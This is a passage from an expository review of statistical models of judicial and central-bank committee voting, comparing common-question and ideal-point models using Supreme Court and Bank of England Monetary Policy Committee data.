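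The precision estimates are harder to interpret. Appointed courts decided more than 80% of their cases unanimously, compared with 69% for elected courts, and the estimator treats agreement as a sign of good information. A court whose members dislike dissenting in public would therefore also look well informed. States did not adopt their selection systems at random, so differences in legal culture or in the pool of candidates could produce the same pattern. The first step also omits interactions between case and judge characteristics, although the judges' estimated precision varies by more than the simulations suggest is safe.

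The finding about open-mindedness largely reflects the jump in FLEX. The estimates imply that life appointees vote to overturn in 61% of cases and elected judges in 66%. The prior probability that overturning is correct is about 0.66 to 0.67 for both groups. Life appointees vote to overturn only when they put that probability at 0.90 or higher, so they count as leaning towards upholding, and every vote to overturn counts as a change of mind. Most elected judges count as leaning towards overturning, so only their votes to uphold count as changes of mind. Life appointees therefore score high because they are strongly biased against overturning, which is the right answer more often than not.

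The estimates also conflict with the data, for unknown reasons. Averaged over all states, they imply that about 66% of votes are to overturn, but the paper's summary of its data puts the share at 36%. Averaging over states instead of cases could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Swapped vote labels in either the estimation or the data summary would explain it, since 64% of the recorded votes are to uphold. If the labels were swapped in the estimation, the precision figures would still hold, because precision doesn't depend on which vote is which. But each bias π would become 1 − π, and elected judges would be more reluctant to overturn, not less.

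### The Court since 2008

No published study appears to have estimated precision and bias for the Supreme Court with votes cast after the 2008 term. Hansen and colleagues changed the method but kept the original data. As a result, there are no estimates for Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson, and those for Roberts and Alito come from their first few terms. The ideology scores that Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn derive from the justices' votes are more current and ran through the 2022 term, according to Truscott and Romano (2025), but they treat ideology as the only source of disagreement between justices.

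## Testing the common question against purely ideological voting

The Martin-Quinn scores come from an ideal-point model, the main rival to the common-question model. In an ideal-point model, each justice has a preferred position on a line from liberal to conservative, and each case offers two outcomes on the same line. A justice votes for the outcome nearer her own position. Neither outcome is the right one, and she has no reason to care what her colleagues know. If this model is correct, the estimates of γ1 and γ0 describe some other feature of the cases, and precision does not measure knowledge of the law.

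### How a position becomes a vote

Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, estimated the positions of the 29 justices who served between 1953 and 1999. Let x be a justice's position, a the position of the policy that results if the Court affirms the lower court, and r the position that results if it reverses. The justice compares her squared distances from the two outcomes, and her preference for reversal is

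(x − a)² − (x − r)² + ε = α + βx + ε, with α = a² − r² and β = 2(r − a).

A justice votes to reverse if α + βx + ε is positive, where the noise ε is standard normal and independent across justices. The probability of a vote to reverse is therefore Φ(α + βx).

Suppose a lower court's ruling puts policy at 0 and a reversal would move it to 1, in the conservative direction. Then α = −1 and β = 2. Martin and Quinn place Justice Kennedy at 1.345, so his total before noise is 1.69 and he votes to reverse with probability 0.95. Justice Souter, at 0.245, does so with probability 0.31, and Justice Stevens, at −0.555, with probability 0.02. The most likely result, with probability 0.51, is a 5–4 reversal by Rehnquist, Thomas, Scalia, O'Connor and Kennedy.

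Nobody observes a and r, so Martin and Quinn estimated α and β for each of 3,450 cases along with the justices' positions. The votes alone don't determine which end of the line is left and which is right, since reversing the sign of every position and every β changes no probability. Martin and Quinn solved this label-switching problem by assuming in advance roughly where nine of the justices stood, with William Douglas on the left and Rehnquist on the right.

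A second version of the model, in which positions can drift from term to term, classified 76% of the votes correctly, compared with 74% for the version with fixed positions and 63% for always guessing reversal. The online dataset Martin-Quinn Scores extends these estimates back to the 1937 term.

These success rates cover only divided decisions. Martin and Quinn dropped unanimous cases because they provide no information about how the justices differ. In the mixture model, unanimous cases are the clearest evidence of the state, and they make up 28% to 44% of cases in Iaryczower and Shum's four issue areas. The two studies therefore can't be ranked by how well their models fit the data.

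### The same votes under both models

An ideal-point model can produce exactly the same votes as a common question. Suppose every reversal moves policy one unit to the right. In half the cases the lower court's ruling was at 0, as in the worked vote, and in the other half it was further left, at −1. The justices vote purely on ideology, but all of them are more willing to reverse the rulings at −1.

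A researcher who fits the mixture model will find two states that make the votes independent. State 1 is a ruling at −1 and state 0 a ruling at 0. The second step of the estimation then gives every justice a precision of exactly 2, because Φ⁻¹(γ1) is 1 + 2x, Φ⁻¹(γ0) is −1 + 2x, and their difference is 2 for any x. The cutoff is 1/2 − x. With an even prior and sincere voting, the justices would look like this:

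| Justice | Position x | γ1 (ruling at −1) | γ0 (ruling at 0) | Apparent bias π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 3.884 | 1.00 | 1.00 | below 0.01 |
| Kennedy | 1.345 | 1.00 | 0.95 | below 0.01 |
| Souter | 0.245 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Breyer | −0.156 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Stevens | −0.555 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Stevens would appear to be a reasonably well-informed judge who demands strong proof that the lower court erred, even though no judge in this example is looking for an error. Real rulings vary by degrees, so sorting them into two states would not make the votes fully independent. But the remaining dependence would not refute the common question, since it also arises when some legal questions are clearer than others.

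An ideal-point model can also fit the votes well when the law strongly influences all nine justices. If the party asking for reversal has the better legal argument, and every justice gives that argument the same weight, it adds the same amount to every justice's total, and the estimated α absorbs it.

### When justices move in opposite directions

The two models imply different voting patterns when cases differ in ideological direction. Suppose that cases like the worked vote alternate with their mirror image, in which the ruling was at 1 and a reversal would move policy to 0. Kennedy votes to reverse with probability 0.95 in the first kind of case and 0.05 in the second, and Stevens with probability 0.02 in the first and 0.98 in the second. Each justice votes to reverse in half of all cases. Votes covary positively among the five conservatives and among the four liberals, and negatively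 between the two groups.

An unrestricted mixture model would fit these votes perfectly, with γ1 above γ0 for one group and below it for the other. But Iaryczower and Shum require γ1 to be at least γ0 for every justice. Under that restriction, the best fit follows the conservatives, who are more numerous and agree with one another more closely. The closest fit to the liberals' votes is then γ1 = γ0 = 0.5, a precision of zero. Souter, Breyer, Ginsburg and Stevens would appear to vote at random, while Kennedy would have a precision of 3.4.

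The published estimates may have a milder form of this problem. In criminal cases, three liberals, William Brennan (0.62), Thurgood Marshall (0.72) and Ginsburg, have the lowest precisions among the 31 justices, and three conservatives, Thomas, Roberts (3.21) and Rehnquist (2.90), have the highest. Among the 29 justices in both studies, the correlation between these precisions and Martin and Quinn's fixed positions is about 0.6. It is more likely that the precision estimates include some ideological disagreement than that conservatives understand criminal law so much better.

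### Whether colleagues affect a judge's vote

An ideological judge's vote depends on her own position and the case, so her colleagues should not affect it. If judges face a common question and vote strategically, or share what they know, a judge's vote should also depend on who else is on the panel. Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2016), in *Can Words Get in the Way?*, tested this on criminal cases in the US courts of appeals, where panels of three judges decide whether a trial court applied the law correctly.

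The test needs random assignment, because otherwise judges who sit with Republicans might hear different cases. The appeals courts assign judges more or less at random, and Iaryczower and colleagues checked this in 3,239 cases by trying to predict the judges' traits from the type of crime and the legal issue. The case characteristics were not jointly significant in any of six regressions, even at the 10% level.

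They then regressed 9,717 individual votes on the traits of the judge's two colleagues, controlling for the case, the circuit and the year, and in most versions for the judge's own traits. The colleagues' traits were jointly significant at the 10% level in all four versions of the regression, with p-values between 0.048 and 0.076. Each Republican colleague lowered the chance of a vote to overturn by 1.7 percentage points, and each female colleague by about 5 points. Ten years of political experience in a colleague raised it by 2 to 3 points.

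This is moderate evidence at best against purely ideological voting, though Iaryczower and colleagues call it strong. No single trait is significant at the 5% level, and the four versions reuse the same votes, so they do not independently confirm one another.

For the Supreme Court, the corresponding evidence comes from Iaryczower and Shum's informal test, in which colleagues' editorial scores mattered for a justice's vote in basic rights and criminal cases. In economics cases, all four coefficients on those scores were below 0.06 in absolute value, with standard errors between 0.48 and 0.94. The test can count against ideological voting, but small coefficients cannot support it over sincere voting on a common question, because justices voting sincerely would also ignore their colleagues.

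A positive result could also come from peer pressure or a norm of consensus, since colleagues' views could then affect a judge's vote even if no case had a right answer. Suppose an ideological judge would overturn 40% of decisions on her own view, a Democratic colleague 30% and a Republican colleague 20%. If she gives way in 38% of the cases in which both colleagues oppose her, replacing two Democratic colleagues with two Republicans lowers her rate of votes to overturn by 3.4 points, which is the size of the estimated effect.

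The direction of the effect also fits poorly with strategic voting by judges who do not talk to one another. If Republicans are more reluctant to overturn, a Republican colleague's vote to overturn is strong evidence of an error, while her vote to uphold is only weak evidence that there was no error. A strategic judge whose two colleagues are split should then be more willing to overturn when those colleagues are Republicans. The estimate has the opposite sign, although it is imprecise. Judges who move towards their colleagues may have learned from them in discussion, or may prefer not to dissent.

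Iaryczower and colleagues recognise that vote-trading across cases would also violate the test, but consider it unusual in courts. Their main reason for assuming a common question is that appeals judges' legal task is to look for errors. They assume that judges who knew all the relevant facts and law would reasonably agree on whether there was an error. This assumption is more plausible for routine criminal appeals than for Supreme Court cases.

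### Whether ideological voting can be refuted

The peer test checks whether something beyond ideology affects votes. A more basic question is which votes, if any, the ideological model rules out. Degan and Merlo (2008), in *Do Voters Vote Ideologically?*, answered it for elections, where the model assumes that voters choose the candidate ideologically closest to them. A single election can never refute the model, because any vote can be explained by some voter position. The model becomes refutable when researchers know the candidates' positions and see the same person vote in more elections than there are ideological dimensions.

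For example, suppose that on a single left-right line the midpoint between the two presidential candidates is 0 and the midpoint between the two House candidates is 0.5. Anyone who votes for the conservative House candidate must be to the right of 0.5, so they should also vote for the conservative presidential candidate. A conservative House vote combined with a liberal presidential vote would contradict the model.

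Degan and Merlo looked for such combinations in surveys from seven US presidential election years between 1972 and 2000. With one ideological dimension, only 3.3% of voters' choices for president and House were inconsistent with ideological voting. This is a lower bound because, when a candidate's position was unknown, Degan and Merlo assumed the position most favourable to the model.

Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, statistically tested the model of purely ideological voting on the elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008. They used two ideological dimensions and let voters weigh them differently, and still rejected the model at the 99% level. A model that allows no exceptions can fail such a test even if few voters contradict it. The data were consistent with ideological voting only when Henry and Mourifié added a term for "valence", meaning qualities such as competence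 or charisma. This term had to vary by about as much as the average squared ideological distance between two candidates of the same party.

No such test is possible for the Supreme Court, because there is no separate record of where the two outcomes of a case lie. The candidates' positions in these election studies come mostly from their votes in Congress, whereas Martin and Quinn infer the outcomes' positions from the votes they want to explain. Their model still restricts the votes somewhat, because nine justices vote on each case. Without noise, a fixed order of nine justices on one line allows only 18 of the 512 possible vote patterns, which are the two unanimous ones and those in which everyone to the left of some point opposes everyone to the right. Once the model includes noise, every pattern is possible, but out-of-order votes are unlikely.

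*Do the Justices Vote Like Policy Makers?* (Fischman 2015) compared the justices' votes with an outside measure of policy positions, the sides that the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the US Chamber of Commerce took in Supreme Court cases. The justices' alignments departed substantially from the policy dimensions that the groups' positions defined. This counts against a Court that votes along a single policy line, but it does not establish that the justices were answering a common question. The statistical method could not show whether the departures came from other policy concerns or from disagreement about legal method, and Fischman's reading of the cases suggested some of both. In the common-question model, a lasting disagreement about legal method would itself appear as a difference in bias.

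### Estimated bias and political party

In the benchmark estimates, a justice's bias in the common-question model is not related to her position on the liberal-conservative line, although it should be if bias captures ideology. For the nine justices of 1994–2004, the correlation between bias in economics cases and Martin and Quinn's positions is about −0.05. Stevens and O'Connor have nearly the same bias, at 0.63 and 0.64, even though Stevens is the most liberal of the nine and O'Connor is well to his right. The correlation is probably weak because plaintiffs in these cases are sometimes on the liberal side and sometimes on the conservative side, so a justice's ideology favors the plaintiff in some cases and the defendant in others.

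Iaryczower and Shum therefore estimated another version of the model that distinguishes conservative from liberal plaintiffs and lets the effect vary with the justice's party. In economics cases, Republicans' average bias is 0.42 when the plaintiff's side is conservative and 0.62 when it is liberal, so they require odds of about 0.7 to rule for a conservative plaintiff and 1.6 for a liberal one. Democrats' bias hardly changes.

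This asymmetry does not show that only Republicans vote ideologically. Suppose the justices' prior for liberal plaintiffs were 0.51 but had been estimated at 0.61. Correcting the estimate would move both parties together, roughly halving the Republicans' shift and giving the Democrats an equal shift in the opposite direction. The votes determine the gap between the parties, but each party's share of it depends on the prior.

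The party labels also make the comparison less clear. Iaryczower and Shum describe the variable as the nominating president's party, but they count Brennan and Lewis Powell, whom the Republican presidents Eisenhower and Nixon appointed, as Democrats. The Republican group includes Earl Warren and Stevens, whom Martin and Quinn place to the left of zero.

In basic rights cases, justices of both parties are more inclined to rule for the plaintiff when that is the liberal vote, and the effect is only slightly stronger for Democrats. If voting were purely ideological, Republicans would be less inclined to rule for the plaintiff in those cases. Yet Martin and Quinn's positions correlate more strongly with justices' voting records in civil rights (0.86 in absolute value) than in economics (0.70). Part of the ideological difference may again be showing up in the precision estimates, which in basic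 rights cases are 1.16 for Brennan and 2.72 for Thomas.

More recent votes show a growing division between the parties. *The Supreme Court's Pro-Wealthy Bias Is Growing* (2026), from the advocacy group Roosevelt Forward, reports that researchers classified 1,782 economic cases by whether each outcome favoured the rich or the poor. They found that justices from the two parties increasingly differed in how often they voted for the wealthy, in almost all types of case. This trend would arise if justices voted ideologically, or if they answered a common question but the two parties' standards of proof had moved apart. In either case, averages over 1953 to 2008, such as the figures of 0.42 and 0.62, may understate the present gap.

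## Estimates for the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee

The assumption that all members are answering the same question is easier to defend for a central bank than for a court. The UK government gives the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee an inflation target, now 2%, and the Bank tells members to vote for the interest rate they think most likely to achieve it. In state 1, inflationary pressure is high enough to require the higher of the two rates under discussion.

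The committee has nine members with one vote each. In the years that Hansen and colleagues studied, five were internal members, who also held senior executive posts at the Bank, such as Governor or chief economist. Britain's finance minister, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, chose the four external members from outside the Bank, and most served part-time. All nine received the same staff briefings and attended the same discussions. At the end of each meeting, the Governor proposed a rate that he expected a majority to support, and members either voted for it or named another. The Bank published every vote.

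The data run from June 1997 to March 2009, when the committee shifted its focus to buying assets. They cover 142 regular meetings, 13 internal members and 14 external ones. Because some survey data are missing, the estimates use 137 meetings, with roughly 1,200 votes in total. All nine members voted at 117 of these meetings.

### Turning interest rates into two options

Members voted for nine different changes in the interest rate over these years, from a cut of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of half a point, but the model allows only two options per meeting. *How Experts Decide* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2013), a working-paper version of the study, explains in detail how the votes are coded. When members voted for two different rates, a vote for the higher one counts as 1 and a vote for the lower one as 0. A vote for a quarter-point rise is a 1 if the alternative was no change,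 and a 0 if the alternative was a half-point rise.

In the 36% of meetings that ended unanimously, the votes do not show what the alternative was. Hansen and colleagues inferred it from a Reuters survey in which 30 to 50 market economists gave probabilities for each possible decision a few days before the meeting. They took the two rates with the highest average probabilities as the options. In every unanimous meeting, the committee chose one of these two rates.

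This procedure can be sensitive to small differences in the survey. Suppose the committee unanimously raises the rate by a quarter point, and the economists had given that decision an 80% probability, a half-point rise 11% and no change 9%. The committee then appears to have rejected a larger rise, so all nine votes count as 0. If the 11% and 9% had been swapped, all nine would count as 1.

The August 2025 meeting shows what the coding discards. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025), four members voted to cut the rate from 4.25% to 4%, four voted to keep it at 4.25%, and Alan Taylor voted to cut it to 3.75%. No option had a majority, so the Chair asked members to choose between 4% and 4.25%, and Taylor joined the four who wanted 4%. Semafor's *Bank of England cuts rates following historic split vote* (2025)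 reports that the committee had never needed a second round of voting before.

With the options from the second round, four members vote 1 and five vote 0, and Taylor looks the same as Governor Andrew Bailey. If the options were instead the two cuts, everyone except Taylor would vote 1, and Bailey would look the same as the members who opposed any cut. Three-way splits were rare before 2009, so they can't have affected the estimates much. A more general problem is that the coding treats a disagreement over a quarter point the same as one over a full point.

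### Market expectations as a measure of the prior

Iaryczower and Shum estimated the prior for the Supreme Court from recorded facts about each case, while Hansen and colleagues used outside forecasts. Their main measure is the probability that economists in the Reuters survey gave the higher rate, divided by the combined probability they gave both rates. In the working paper's example, economists give a half-point rise 23.75% and a quarter-point rise 71.25%, so the measure is 23.75/95 = 0.25. A second measure comes from the prices of options on short-term interest rates, which reflect what traders expected on the first day of the meeting.

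Neither measure is itself the prior. Both predict what the committee will do, whereas the prior is a probability about the economy. Hansen and colleagues therefore let the data determine how the measures and the prior are related:

ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = −2.35 + 5.75 × survey − 0.55 × options.

The estimated prior follows market expectations closely. It is 0.26 when the survey and options measures are both 0.25, 0.56 when both are 0.5, and 0.82 when both are 0.75. The prior depends almost entirely on the survey, since the coefficient on the options measure is small and statistically insignificant. The estimation uses no inflation or growth figures from before or after the meeting.

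Members also see staff forecasts that the market does not, especially in the months when the Bank prepares its quarterly *Inflation Report*. If those forecasts dominated members' beliefs, the survey should predict votes less well in those months. Hansen and colleagues found no sign of this. Accounting for those months in the estimates also left the differences between the groups unchanged.

The rest of the method is the two-step estimation described earlier, with interaction terms that let internal and external members react differently to expectations. A typical member cast too few votes for separate estimates, so all internal members share one precision and one bias, and all external members share another pair. The vote probabilities also depend on whether a rate rise was one of the options. The second step produces a precision and a bias for every meeting, which Hansen and colleagues average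 over time.

### Precision and bias of internal and external members

Hansen and colleagues report 95% ranges instead of standard errors. They drew 500 sets of first-step coefficients from the estimated sampling distribution and repeated the second step for each set to obtain these ranges. The table converts their results to the notation used here. They measure expertise by the standard deviation of the noise, which is the inverse of precision, and their preference parameter is 1 − π.

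| Parameter | Internal members | External members |
|---|---|---|
| Precision θ | 2.56 (2.08 to 2.86) | 1.85 (1.43 to 2.22) |
| Bias π, sincere voting | 0.35 (0.24 to 0.48) | 0.66 (0.56 to 0.74) |
| Bias π, strategic voting | 0.46 | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |

The estimate of the internal members' strategic bias is 0.46, but its published range is 0.52 to 0.57 after conversion, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. The ranges reflect only sampling error, not uncertainty about the model itself.

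The first finding is that members' own assessments matter a great deal. A vote counts as right if it matches the state that the estimator infers from the votes. When the prior is even, an internal member with no private signal would always vote for the higher rate and be right half the time. With her signal, she is right about 90% of the time. Averaged over all values of the prior, accuracy in the working paper is 92% for internal members and 86% for external ones, which is 20 and 14 percentage points higher than without signals. So two members with identical preferences will often vote differently.

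Internal members also have higher estimated precision. They may know more, since they work full-time at the Bank and direct its analysts. But they hold five of the nine votes and work closely together. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement will raise their estimated precision and lower that of the external members who disagree with them.

The third finding is that internal members are more hawkish, meaning readier to vote for high rates. As reported earlier, this gap nearly disappears if members are assumed to vote strategically. Even if they vote sincerely, the gap need not reflect different preferences. The working paper derives a similar voting threshold from a standard macroeconomic model, where thresholds differ because members disagree about how the economy works. A member whose forecasting model usually implies higher rates would be indistinguishable from one who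 dislikes inflation more.

Hansen and colleagues tried to find out whether internal members' hawkishness comes from their executive posts or from their careers in central banking. When they regrouped members by whether they had worked in a central bank before joining the committee, the gap in bias widened slightly, and they concluded that careers explain the hawkishness better. However, only one external member, Charles Goodhart, had such a career, so there is little evidence to separate the two explanations. Grouping members by age, doctorate, or earlier work in universities or the private sector produced no significant differences.

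The averages also hide a pattern in the bias calculated for each meeting. The model gives each group one fixed standard of proof, so this bias should not depend on what the market expected. The next table shows the results of putting the published first-step coefficients into the formulas, assuming sincere voting and setting the survey and options measures to the same value.

| Both measures of expectations | Internal bias, rise an option | External bias, rise an option | Internal bias, no rise an option | External bias, no rise an option |
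|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

External members' bias hardly changes with market expectations, as the model requires. Internal members' bias falls steeply as the market becomes more confident of the higher rate. When the market expects the lower rate, the two groups look about equally dovish, and external members have the higher precision (2.5 against 1.8 when a rise is an option). The hawkishness of internal members therefore comes from meetings in which the market did not expect the lower rate.

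One possible reason is that the survey asks economists to predict the committee's decision. Internal members form a majority, so a good forecaster will try to anticipate their votes. The survey will then follow internal members' votes more closely than a shared belief about the economy would, and the second step will attribute the excess to bias. The calculation also uses point estimates of coefficients, some of which are imprecise. In simulations, Hansen and colleagues found that the estimated bias varies from meeting to meeting even when the true bias is constant, and that averaging the estimates recovers the true value. The average is reliable only if the survey measures the same prior for internal and external members.

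Both groups also appear much more willing to vote for the higher rate when a rise is one of the options. For internal members with even expectations, bias drops from 0.74 to 0.24. The formula for the prior doesn't include whether a rise was an option, so if members believed that rises are discussed mainly when the economy needs them, that belief would look like a change in their standard of proof. This is an example of the trade-off between prior and bias described earlier.

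### Why the gain from extra members tapers

Hansen and colleagues used the estimates to ask how a committee's size affects its accuracy. For n similar members, with n odd, the probability that the majority is right is

ρ Σ C(n, m) γ1^m (1 − γ1)^(n−m) + (1 − ρ) Σ C(n, m) (1 − γ0)^m γ0^(n−m).

Both sums run over every number m of correct votes that makes a majority, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the n members.

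With an even prior, the internal members' estimates imply a cutoff of 0.41 and vote probabilities of γ1 = 0.94 and γ0 = 0.15. A single internal member is right with probability (0.94 + 0.85)/2, or 89%. A committee of five is wrong only if at least three members err. The probability of this is 0.2% in state 1 and 2.6% in state 0, or 1.4% on average. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way.

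| Number of members | Internal members only | External members only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 80.8% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| 7 | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 95.9% |

Going from one internal member to five adds about nine percentage points, and going from five to nine adds about one. The gain shrinks because a committee of five well-informed members already makes few errors. It shrinks more slowly for external members, and Hansen and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 neutral members with a precision of 1 to match five internal ones.

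On this basis, they suggest that the European Central Bank's Governing Council, then with 24 members, and the 19-member US Federal Open Market Committee may be too large, though they note that big and varied economies may need more regional views. The model includes no disadvantages of size, so the case for a small committee depends on adding some from outside it, such as slower discussion and members who leave the preparation to others.

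The calculation assumes that members' mistakes are independent. If a flawed staff forecast misled everyone in 5% of meetings, so that members voted confidently for the wrong rate, no committee could be right more than 95% of the time. Both the nine-point gain and the one-point gain would then shrink by a twentieth, though the gain would still taper after five members.

Shared mistakes matter more for the choice between internal and external members. If internal members all followed one staff forecast that was right 89% of the time, a committee of them would be right 89% of the time, whatever its size. Five external members with independent views would together be right 92% of the time, although each is less accurate individually. The simulation can't show this benefit because it treats internal members' signals as independent too. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that external members may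 add diversity that the model does not capture. They also warn that the simulation removes members' votes but not their influence on the discussion.

### Whether external members moderate the internal ones

The economist Alan Blinder argued that outsiders could offset central bankers' excessive fear of inflation. The estimates support this only for some meetings. The table gives the probability that the majority is right under sincere voting, calculated from the same estimates.

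| Prior ρ | Five internal | Five internal, four external | Nine internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.2% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 0.75 | 96.8% | 98.6% | 98.3% |

When the prior favours the higher rate, internal members are too ready to vote for it, and external members correct them. When the prior favours the lower rate, external members need so much evidence to vote for the higher one that they do so only half the time when it is right. Internal members' hawkishness then helps, and adding external members makes the committee worse. Hansen and colleagues conclude that these effects roughly cancel out. In the three rows here, four external members add about half a percentage point on average, and four more internal members add about one.

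These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the estimates, and under strategic voting external members would have little bias to moderate.

### Reaction functions and differences in taste

Earlier studies of the committee mostly estimated reaction functions, which are equations that relate the rate each member votes for to expected inflation and economic activity. In *Preference Heterogeneity in Monetary Policy Committees*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2008) used 901 votes by 18 members between 1997 and 2006. In their model, a member's preferred rate rises with expected inflation by

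b = 1 + c/(w + d),

where w is the weight she gives to stabilising output relative to inflation, and c and d describe the economy and are the same for everyone. A member who cares more about output responds less to expected inflation. All members use the public's expectations, so a difference in b can come only from a difference in w.

Members' estimated responses to inflation expected a year ahead range from 0.04 for Sushil Wadhwani (standard error 0.13) to 1.28 for DeAnne Julius (standard error 0.40), both external members. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia rejected the hypothesis that all members respond to inflation as the committee does. They also concluded that external members generally react more strongly to unemployment. The median estimates support this for forecasts six and nine months ahead, but at twelve months the median response is slightly stronger among internal members, at −0.87 against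 −0.84 for external members.

In *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making* (2007, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008), Besley, Meads and Surico used the Bank's own forecasts of inflation and output and assumed that all members shared them. Across 971 votes, they found differences in members' average preferred rates and in how gradually members changed their votes. But members responded to the forecasts in much the same way, with no significant gap between internal and external members. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether members respond differently to inflation, and neither allows members to hold different views of the same forecast.

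Donald Kohn, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, discussed the paper at a conference. In Kohn (2008), *Expertise and Macroeconomic Policy*, he called rate decisions "judgment calls" informed by forecasts and discussion. If members' judgements differ in quality, the effect of poor information can look like a strong preference in a reaction function.

Suppose two members are both neutral, with a bias of 0.5, but one has a precision of 3 and the other a precision of 1. When the public evidence points to low rates and the prior is 0.3, the well-informed member votes for the higher rate 29% of the time and the poorly informed one 17% of the time, so the poorly informed member looks dovish. When the prior is 0.7, the figures are 71% and 83%, and she looks hawkish. Her votes respond more to the public evidence because her private information is weaker. A researcher who assumed that both members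 were equally well informed would conclude that she cares unusually strongly about expected inflation.

Differences in precision have a modest effect on votes at the values estimated for the Bank of England. When the prior is 0.3, a neutral member with a precision of 2.56 would vote for the higher rate 29% of the time, and one with a precision of 1.85 would do so 26% of the time. Lower precision alone therefore can't explain why external members appear so much more dovish under sincere voting.

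One advantage of reaction functions over the binary model is that they keep the size of each member's preferred change. For example, Taylor's vote for a half-point cut in August 2025 would count as a vote for a lower rate than Bailey's.

### What later inflation could add

Unlike judges' rulings, interest-rate decisions are followed by later evidence, in the form of inflation figures. Researchers could in principle use these figures to check whether the state inferred from the votes is related to the economy.

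But inflation depends partly on the rate the committee chose. If the committee chooses the rate the economy needs, whether higher or lower, inflation should end up near the target. It should miss the target only after a mistake, ending up above it if the rate was too low and below it if the rate was too high. Later inflation is therefore better evidence of the committee's errors than of which rate the economy needed when the committee chose correctly.

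Mistakes are hard to see because a quarter-point error in one month has a small effect on inflation compared with energy prices or exchange rates, and the committee can correct it at the next meeting. A feasible test would compare narrow votes with unanimous ones. In the model, the higher rate is much more likely to have been right after a 5–4 vote for the lower rate than after a 9–0 vote for it, so inflation should exceed earlier forecasts more often after the narrow votes. If it didn't, the votes would probably reflect taste, or a shared opinion unrelated to later inflation.

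Such a comparison would also reveal shared mistakes, which can't be detected from votes alone. A large miss after a unanimous vote is evidence that all nine members were wrong, whereas the two-step method treats unanimity as near-proof that they were right. A few misses would not be enough to establish a shared mistake, because later shocks would explain many of them.

Past outcomes may also change how members influence one another. Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2025) found that groups lean towards the members whose models have recently fitted the data better. If rate-setters do the same, the common prior will depend on whose forecasts have recently done well, and a survey of outside economists may not capture that.

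### Later estimates and other central banks

No published study appears to have re-estimated precision and bias for the Bank of England using votes cast after March 2009. Later structural work on the committee has focused on how members' voting changes over their terms. Few votes from the long period of near-zero interest rates after 2009 would be informative, but the close votes of recent years would be more so.

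Researchers have extended the approach to the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee. Formal dissent there is rare, so they use members' recommendations from transcripts of the committee's discussions. In *Sequential Deliberation in Collective Decision-Making*, López-Moctezuma (2018) studied recommendations from 1970 to 2008. The model closest to the Bank of England one, in which members have private signals but do not learn from earlier speakers, explained 76% of the recommendations. A purely ideological model explained 86%, and a model in which members also learn from earlier speakers explained 92%. These results are evidence against applying the first model to members who speak in turn, but weaker evidence against using it for the Bank of England, where the data are final votes.

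In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) studied the same period with a model in which members also care about their reputations. They found that the typical governor is more dovish and better informed than the typical regional president. Hansen and colleagues had suggested that the presidents might be better informed, because each has a large research staff while the governors share one. The two groups overlap considerably, since 24% of presidents are more dovish than the median governor and 16% are better informed.

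In both countries, the group that works at the centre of the institution is estimated to be better informed. That group is the more hawkish one at the Bank of England but the more dovish one at the Federal Reserve. Its higher estimated precision may reflect better information, since central staff produce the main forecasts, or it may again reflect agreement among close colleagues.

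## Reputation, dissent costs and the power of the chair

In the basic model, each vote reflects the member's own opinion, but members may have other reasons for voting as they do. A new central banker may vote for high rates to look tough on inflation, a judge may side with two colleagues to avoid writing a dissent, and a committee member may support whatever the chair proposes.

Each motive changes what can be inferred from the votes. A member who wants to look tough seems to need less evidence to vote for high rates than she really does. Members who avoid open disagreement seem better informed than they are, because the estimator treats agreement as a sign of precise information. If all members follow the chair, the estimated hidden variable may be the chair's proposal instead of the right answer.

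### Why new members would vote for high rates

Hansen and McMahon (2016), in *First Impressions Matter*, modelled the first motive and estimated the model on the Bank of England's votes. In the model, each member serves one period as a newcomer and then one as a veteran. Members dislike inflation that misses the target, but they also want high output. Output rises only when inflation is higher than the public expected, so a member who cares about output wants the public to expect low inflation. The public does not know how much weight, w, each member puts on output.

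A veteran votes for the higher rate when the odds of state 1 are at least

π/(1 − π) = (L0 + w·d0)/(L1 − w·d1).

L0 is the harm from missing the inflation target when the committee wrongly sets the high rate, and L1 is the harm when it wrongly sets the low one. The d terms measure how much the high rate lowers inflation in each state. A larger w raises the required odds, because a high rate reduces output.

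A newcomer has one more thing to consider. Members with a high w vote for low rates more often, so a low vote makes the public suspect a high w and expect more inflation once the newcomer is a veteran. If e is the resulting rise in expected inflation, discounted because it comes later, the newcomer's required odds are

π/(1 − π) = (L0 + w(d0 − e0))/(L1 − w(d1 − e1)).

Suppose that every L and d equals 1 and both e terms equal 0.5. A member with w = 0.2 requires odds of 1.22 as a newcomer and 1.50 as a veteran. With w = 0.5, the odds rise from 1.67 to 3. A member who cares only about inflation requires even odds at both stages. Hansen and McMahon prove in general that everyone who puts some weight on output is less ready to vote for high rates as a veteran, and that those who care most about output change most. Doves therefore have a stronger reason to act tough at first.

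### What the Bank of England's votes show

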